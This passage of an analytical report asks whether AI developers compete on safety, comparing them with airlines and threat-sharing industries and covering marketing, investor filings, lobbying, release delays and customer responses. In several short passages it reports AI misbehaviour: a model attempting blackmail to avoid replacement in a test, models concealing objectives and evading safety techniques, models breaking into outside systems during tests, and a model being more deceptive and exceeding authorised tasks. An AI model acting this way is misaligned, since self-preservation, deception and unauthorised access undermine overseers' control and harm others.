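In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not stand in the way of properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information. They said they would judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, and that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. They also cited a letter from 2000 in which the Justice Department had cleared energy companies to run a similar exchange, whose rules barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future products.

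The agencies based their reasoning on the type of information and its benefits, and it did not depend on the companies having little competitive stake in security. But a policy statement doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

Congress went further in the *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Under the Act, an exchange of cyber threat indicators or defensive measures between private companies for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). But Congress specified that the Act doesn't permit price fixing, the division of markets, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

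The exemption is now temporary. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and was not in force during the government shutdown that followed. Congress has since extended it for short periods, once retroactively, and the current extension runs out on December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035. A long renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add a provision on government pressure over online speech.

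This uncertainty offers some evidence of how much the exemption matters. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the doubt might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He favours renewal, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. This evidence is weak because the lapses were short and companies could hope that Congress would cover them retroactively. But the Alliance's founders had begun sharing more than a year before the Act passed, with only the agencies' statement as reassurance. The exemption probably matters most to cautious newcomers.

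### Is silence about safety necessary?

Companies can pool safety data even when they compete strongly on safety. Carmakers advertise their crash ratings and security firms sell almost nothing but protection, yet both share data with competitors. Neither pool has faced a well-known antitrust case.

The two pools protect competition in different ways. PARTS relies on combined results, which work well for questions such as how many crashes automatic braking prevents. The Alliance has to share individual details because a security firm needs to know the exact address to block. These details are safe to share because they describe the attacker and reveal little about a member's prices or next product. Both pools use an intermediary that doesn't compete with the members. MITRE keeps carmakers from seeing one another's data, while the Alliance delivers detailed information to rivals and makes sure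 that they contribute.

In both industries, companies share facts about hazards or about how well existing protections work, but keep their designs and plans to themselves. The carmakers' data, for example, described cars already on the road and were about a year and a half old when the January 2025 study came out. Keeping plans out of the shared data seems to matter more legally than whether the companies advertise safety. In 1969, the government accused carmakers of violating antitrust law by agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology, which is very different from measuring how well it works.

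These examples can't show that firms with a large stake will share everything useful, because industries where such firms refused to pool their data are harder to notice than those where they agreed. Carmakers also don't give PARTS the software that makes one braking system better than another, and Volvo's decision to share its seat belt design is famous partly because it was unusual.

A weak stake still helps, mainly because companies that lose little by sharing, such as the airlines, share more willingly. Security firms give up something valuable when they share, and the Alliance has had to make contributing a condition of membership.

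## How do AI developers sell safety to customers, investors and policymakers?

AI developers make three kinds of claim about safety. They say that AI can be made safe, much as airline trade bodies tell the public that flying is safer than driving. They also say that their own company is safe. Sometimes they say it is safer than other developers, and only this claim breaks the airline norm.

It isn't always obvious whether a company is promoting its own safety or comparing itself with competitors. Anthropic describes itself as "an AI safety and research company" on its website, including on the page for *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The phrase doesn't mention OpenAI or Google, but a customer could easily conclude that other AI companies care less about safety. JetBlue left passengers to draw a similar conclusion about other airlines when it advertised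 its "New Planes".

### Customers

In August 2026, Gioino reported Amodei's claim that corporate buyers find Anthropic's models less risky than competitors'. *Fortune* had already published an article in December 2025 about how Anthropic's safety-first approach won over big business.

Anthropic often sells these buyers something more practical than protection from catastrophe. In September 2026 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a way of detecting misuse of its models. This usually requires a developer to keep some record of what customers ask its models to do, and many banks and hospitals don't want an outside company holding that data. Anthropic said it had worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. It told customers that they needed the monitoring too, because criminals sometimes steal a company's login details,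 and this is hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic.

Anthropic was partly solving a problem that its own caution had caused. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention among the troubles of the company's Fable model during a quarter of slower growth. A safeguard can therefore put customers off until the developer makes it convenient.

Anthropic has also directly compared its models' safety with that of rivals, which no large airline does in its advertising. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said it suspected the model was "the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". It also said the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model, and published results for competitors' models beside its own.

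One reason may be that AI developers can measure some kinds of safety quickly. Suppose one model falls for 5% of prompt injection attacks and another for 10%. In 1,000 attacks on each, about 50 would succeed against the first and about 100 against the second, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. It might take centuries of flights to show that one airline crashes half as often as another. But the test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try, and no similar test can measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. A developer can therefore offer much better evidence that its model is "harder to trick" than that it is "best-aligned".

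OpenAI and Google more often compare a new model with their own earlier ones. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI said that 2.1% of the model's responses were deceptive, down from 4.8% for its older o3 model. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet. Both companies also publish system cards or model cards, which are technical reports on how a model performed in tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. Such reports can include unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, reported that in a fictional scenario, the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

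Ordinary customers can more easily understand protections for teenagers. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Parents can link their account to their child's, limit when the child uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Like USAir after its crashes, OpenAI was addressing people who had already heard the bad news. Google lets parents manage younger children's use of Gemini through its Family Link service.

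The harshest comparisons have come from company heads on social media. In January 2026 Musk shared a post linking ChatGPT to several deaths and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Altman replied that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's car company Tesla. He also criticised decisions about Musk's chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images that regulators were then investigating. The two men were also fighting each other in court, so the exchange was not ordinary marketing. Still, each told the public that the other's products were dangerous, which airline executives have avoided doing even just after a competitor's crash.

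### Investors

Anthropic gave investors a much gloomier account of safety than it gives customers. It published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised more than $81 billion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety, on its first page, as a reason for the company's unusual structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic calls this "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

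An investor could take this as reassurance that the company won't take reckless risks for a quick profit, or as a warning that it might give up profits. Mowshowitz doubts that the structure does much for safety. He thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO prospectus run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned the models are (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human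 extinction*). If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the cost.

Anthropic also admitted in its SEC filing that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people had got around some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. It also said that its models' abilities might improve faster than it could develop safety measures, while its commercial success depended on having the best models.

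Much of this candour comes from the law. Shareholders can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to list too many. Customers reading Anthropic's product announcements get no comparable document, although most of the facts in the prospectus were already public. The risk warnings are better evidence of what Anthropic thinks it might be sued over than of how it wants to be seen. Still, they make it hard to say that the company simply tells investors that it is safe.

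Mowshowitz thought the prospectus was too mild. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He thought the company expected to fall behind its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build more capable successors.

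Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could cost it money. Its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could harm its reputation however the courts decide, and lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its public positions on AI safety might also bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". An airline that advertised its maintenance might worry about embarrassment after a crash, but it would be unlikely to expect the government to punish it for advertising.

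OpenAI has told investors for years that safety may come before their returns. In its older investment documents, it advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said that its duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit. When it reorganised as a public benefit corporation in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This is a promise about how OpenAI will make decisions, not a claim that its models are safer than other developers' models.

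Altman made a similar promise in a September 2026 interview with *Fortune*, saying that safety came above any business consideration and that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). That month, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital before going public (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*).

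### Policymakers

Developers mostly tell lawmakers that AI can be made safe if the government sets the right rules. They disagree about which rules those are, and have sometimes changed their minds.

In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill. The following year, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European rules.

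By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that the most capable models needed regulation and independent testing before release. Anthropic had set out its proposals in June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposals would require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, tell a federal agency about serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also wanted a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers could not pick the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

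Amodei asked for more in November, when he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and limiting how quickly developers can use new models to build better ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own.

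The companies and their leaders also spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter and more uniform national rules, raised more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. Meta has financed its own committees to help candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

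### Are the rules meant to shut out rivals?

Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. They usually argue that a rule with a fixed cost hurts small companies more than large ones. Suppose a new law costs each company $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate, so it would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would pay 10%.

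When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has called the people urging an AI slowdown the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism in the Associated Press article. She thought talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that kill people. A developer might prefer to debate future catastrophes, where it can present itself as the careful expert, rather than harm that people hold it responsible for today.

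Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI cited its decision to halt training of its most capable models. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the public wanted to know that developers were building AI safely, which "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves."

Amodei has also argued that the rules should exempt smaller companies that do not work at the frontier, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's proposals would apply only to developers above certain thresholds. This weakens the simplest version of the charge that such rules shield large developers from competition, but does not remove it, because a company just below a threshold may be the most likely to catch up. Rules could also be harder on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because those developers can't monitor every user or withdraw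 a model once people have copies.

The charge became more complicated in October 2026, when *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time, critics mainly complained that the bill was too weak. It would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In the November essay, Amodei called for testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

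A weak bill would do little to keep small competitors out of the market, but it could still benefit Anthropic by replacing stricter rules, including state rules, with ones it could easily comply with. Critics who say the company wants too much regulation and critics who say it wants too little could therefore both be describing self-interest, though they can't both be right about the same provision.

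On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the non-profit Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories ranged from Nate Soares, who fears that advanced AI will kill everyone, to Guillaume Verdon, who wants to develop it faster.

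The accusation about weaker pledges has some basis. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising stronger protections when its models reached certain levels of ability, and described the policy as an internal guide and an example for others. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to hold back on its own if its safety measures were not ready. It argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors carried on. By then, Anthropic had been able to advertise the promise for more than two years without having to make major sacrifices to keep it.

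It is less plausible that Anthropic invented its worries to win business or favourable laws. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before he helped found the company, and in its first years Anthropic had little market position to protect. But someone who sincerely believes in the danger may still favour rules that suit their own company, particularly if they think the world is safer with that company in the lead. Lawmakers therefore have to judge each proposal by its effects rather than by the sincerity of its backers.

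### When a company holds back a model

Publicised restraint is harder to classify than a slogan. A developer that delays a model may lose revenue, which suggests that it is sincere, but it also gets news coverage that portrays it as responsible and its technology as powerful. Outsiders can't compare announced delays with unannounced ones, so they have to judge by how much revenue the company lost and how it used the delay.

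OpenAI faced this suspicion in 2019, when Amodei still worked there. It withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model tiny by today's standards, for nine months because people might misuse it. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, these organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Restricting the release is a sensible safety measure if the model is as capable as Anthropic believed, but it is also effective advertising, because customers learn that Anthropic considers the model too powerful to sell to everyone.

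The warning had some substance. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay fits Anthropic's explanation that it needed time to build protections, though a company that only wanted to look exclusive might have done the same.

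Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations that month. It warned that many other companies might have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic thus went from describing its own caution to suggesting that its rivals might be careless. The comparison was milder than those it had made for Opus 4.5, because it named no company and concerned the future.

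OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks less like advertising. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release because the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. That news might make customers question the company's other models, but OpenAI could also benefit by showing that its tests sometimes stop a release. It has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not have to wait long for a replacement.

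On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

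The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading and 12 days after the statement accusing it of misleading safety branding. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That would be a gain of about $105 billion at the initial offering's $1.5 trillion valuation.

Even so, the rise is poor evidence that Anthropic delayed the model to please investors, or that investors were rewarding safety. There were unconfirmed rumours the previous weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors might have taken this as a sign of better technology. Prices of newly listed shares also move a lot, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was short.

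People also disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both could be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the industry.

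In addition to the delay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) considered these changes a sacrifice too. They are harder to explain as publicity than a delay alone, since a company can announce a delay without taking people away from improving its products. The decision to delay also counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion, a month earlier, that Anthropic would slow down only together with its competitors, although Amodei still wants laws that would bind all of them.

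Amodei would probably say that a delay can be both a safety decision and an advertisement. His theory of a race to the top depends on other companies noticing what Anthropic does. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. On this view, Anthropic should publicise its restraint, because competitors won't feel pressure from restraint they don't hear about. But a company interested only in its image would also publicise its restraint.

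Among these cases, Anthropic's staff transfers and OpenAI's admission that a model had failed its tests are the best evidence of real safety decisions. The Mythos restriction fits both readings about equally well. None of the three decisions was in itself a claim to be safer than a competitor. Similarly, an airline could announce that it had delayed a new route to train its pilots without breaking the norm against competing on safety.

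### Developers that say less about safety

Other developers put less emphasis on safety, though few ignore it. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show they are following EU law. Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

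Meta has mainly promoted its AI models as cheap, widely available and, for several years, open. But in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models should be significantly safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He was comparing two types of product, as Airbus did in its advertisement for four engines. Meta has since become more cautious about which models it makes open, so the argument is less useful to it.

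Musk sells a different idea of safety. He has said that an AI system devoted to finding the truth would be safer for humanity than one trained to be politically acceptable, and he presents Grok as a truth-seeking system. His company therefore says less than Anthropic about tests and safeguards. It hasn't made safety its brand, but Musk still breaks the airline norm by attacking competitors' safety, and he does so more openly than Amodei.

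Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete mostly on price and on making capable models free to download. They also publish some safety results. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the safety of their R1 model, without additional filters, was moderate and comparable to that of a 2024 OpenAI model. This compares DeepSeek's model with a competitor's, but the claim is modest and appeared in a scientific paper rather than an advertisement.

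| Developer | How it presents safety | Does it claim to be safer than rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central to its brand, structure and lobbying | Yes, in product launches and in Amodei's account of why businesses choose it |
| OpenAI | Tests, parental controls and promises about how it makes decisions | Occasionally, as in Altman's reply to Musk |
| Google | Mostly technical reports and comparisons with its own older models | Rarely |
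| Meta | Secondary to price and availability | In 2024, for open models as a group |
| SpaceXAI | Truth-seeking as a form of safety | Yes, mostly through Musk's attacks on competitors |
| DeepSeek | Some test results in scientific papers | No, it has described one model's safety as moderate |

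## Does a reputation for safety win an AI developer business?

Economists measured how much business airlines could lose over safety by looking at how many passengers stayed away after a crash. AI developers have had no close equivalent of a crash, but in 2026 their customers had several reasons to reconsider which company they used. The best documented is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### The weekend of the Pentagon dispute

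On February 27, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not loosen the limits on military use of its Claude models. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day. Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of the US app charts that same day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) measured the reaction using estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled over the two days, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by about 60%.

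ChatGPT's loss was small, though. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday, but people may use it less at weekends, and it had only 2% fewer users than a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of its users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign that month made fun of OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain the jump. Claude had entered the App Store's top ten for the first time by February 13, two weeks before the jump, as 9to5Mac reported, but Sensor Tower's rankings imply that it had fallen out of the top 20 by February 22. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* argues that ChatGPT was already losing ground because users were dissatisfied and could easily try a competitor. The dispute may have prompted some users who were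 already thinking about leaving to do so.

It is harder to tell how many stayed with Claude. In surveys of US adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, 3.0% had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The rise is barely statistically significant, and the first survey came days after the dispute peaked, so there is no figure from before the peak for comparison. A study of card payments by 28 million US consumers found record numbers of paying Claude subscribers. But new subscriptions rose most between January and February, according to the DigitalToday reporter Hwang, which suggests that the advertising is as likely a cause as the dispute.

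YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 people who were paying for both services at the end of 2025. Six months later, 24.7% of them paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. People who pay for two AI services are probably heavy users with strong opinions about quality, so this doesn't show that safety was why more of them kept Claude.

Claude had not become safer to use between Thursday and that Saturday. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and President Trump had made it partisan by calling Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company." Some of the people who switched probably wanted to punish OpenAI or the administration. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back on its own if its safety measures weren't ready, and it did not visibly lose customers afterward. Customers rewarded a public stand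 they could follow in the news, but seem to have paid little attention to a policy change that mattered more for catastrophic risk.

The stand also cost Anthropic some business. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI’s Emerging Vendor Risks* puts the lost contract at $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid it all in one year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so other customers had to work out whether they could still use Claude in their own products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026).

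### Companies that pay for AI

Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. The July figures below are Ramp's August figures minus the changes it reported for August, and the September figures are calculated the same way from October's.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | |
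| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% | Super Bowl campaign, then the break with the Pentagon on February 27 |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins by its models on July 30 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in on September 9 |
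| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that Anthropic was already growing quickly in January. Anthropic's gain of 4.9 percentage points in February was a record at the time, and only the last two days of that month came after the break with the Pentagon. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) put the March gain at 6.3 points. The dispute could have caused the extra 1.4 points, or growth could have continued to accelerate without it.

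Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, did not think performance alone explained Anthropic's success. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, he noted that OpenAI's coding tool was roughly as good and cheaper, but that Anthropic won about 70% of direct contests for businesses buying AI for the first time. He suggested that Claude had become "cool", helped by the contrast with OpenAI over the Pentagon. That is a reputational advantage, but it is not clear that it comes from a reputation for safety. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, he listed the threats to Anthropic's lead as high costs, outages and limits on use.

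Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses. The Decoder notes that they are heavily American, and that the index counts how many companies pay a developer, not how much they spend. In a January 2026 survey of technology chiefs at 100 very large companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, has invested in OpenAI.

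### After the break-ins

A safety failure that customers can blame on one developer resembles a plane crash more closely than a political dispute does. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It had initially missed the last of them (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, 2026). Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses stayed almost level through September and rose by 1.1 percentage points in October.

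The count could hide a loss of spending. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp, so a few large customers could have cut back without affecting the table. Spending per employee in that top 1% fell by about 10% in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* suggests other causes, namely summer holidays, price cuts and a shift to cheaper models. By October, spending had reached a new peak.

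These incidents are weak evidence of how customers would react to something worse. They happened during tests and the victims were outside organisations, so a business using Claude for customer service may not have felt its own systems were in danger. A leak of customers' data would be much more likely to drive them away.

### What buyers will pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Zou, who works for the software company Profound, asked each of them to choose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, or neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the developer trained models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. The value of avoiding a feature is the price rise that would cancel out its effect on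 people's choices:

value of avoiding a feature = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of one extra dollar on choice

A promise that no human would read the conversations made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar a month made them about one point less likely. Zou's more exact estimate of the promise's value is $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and avoiding training on their data was worth $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the same promise of no human readers was worth $15.24.

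These are large sums for a service that often costs about $20 a month, but the choices were hypothetical. Only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other factor.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the protection's economic value. However, participants could easily calculate what a leak would cost them, and the label removed the risk completely, which no real developer can promise to do.

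Business buyers report similar priorities. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, 51% named data handling and privacy controls among their criteria for choosing an AI supplier, ahead of price at 45%. Simpplr's *CIOs evaluating enterprise AI platforms* describes a digital bank that stopped considering a product because the seller could not guarantee to keep the bank's data out of model training. Simpplr sells workplace software, so it had a reason to choose stories like this one. Dataiku, another software seller, reports that companies often switch AI models for financial reasons. These accounts are compatible if buyers first reject suppliers that fail a basic data-protection test and then choose among the rest on quality and price. A developer would then lose a lot of business by falling below the standard but might gain little by far exceeding it.

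### Can customers tell developers apart?

As with prompt injection, tests can quickly separate AI models on factual reliability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they guess when they do not know the answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The next month, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across 1,000 such questions, even the 9-point gap between the Anthropic and OpenAI models would be too large to plausibly be due to chance.

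Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three, but its model guessed much more often than Google's, so a buyer who chose on reputation alone could end up with the less reliable product. The guessing rate isn't a complete measure of reliability, though, because a model with broader knowledge has fewer questions to guess at.

Broader ratings depend more on judgement. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received failing grades.

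The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the disagreement among the experts. The gap of two points between Anthropic and xAI is much less likely to come from such disagreement. Barnett found a similar pattern in aviation, where groups of countries had clearly different risks but the leading airlines did not. The three leading developers also got similar grades for what the index calls existential safety, which is how well a company is prepared to prevent the worst outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, according to the Future of Life Institute. All three got a C+ for how they assess risks.

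These grades measure what companies do and disclose, not how often something goes wrong, as a crash rate does. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Buyers don't seem to treat the grades as decisive. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) gained business customers faster than any other developer in October, three months after its failing grade. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, which Kharazian credits mainly to a good coding tool and a popular AI agent.

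Most people judge developers by experience. When Zou asked users to rank companies by trust, 59% of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT put Claude higher, and 66% put it above Google's Gemini. But only 41% of people who knew of Claude without using it placed it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. ChatGPT was in the top three for 54% of people who did not use it, and Gemini for 60%. So Anthropic's safety message has not made it the most trusted company among people who don't use Claude. Claude's users may trust it because they have found it reliable, or they may have chosen it because they already trusted it.

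### Risks that fall on everyone

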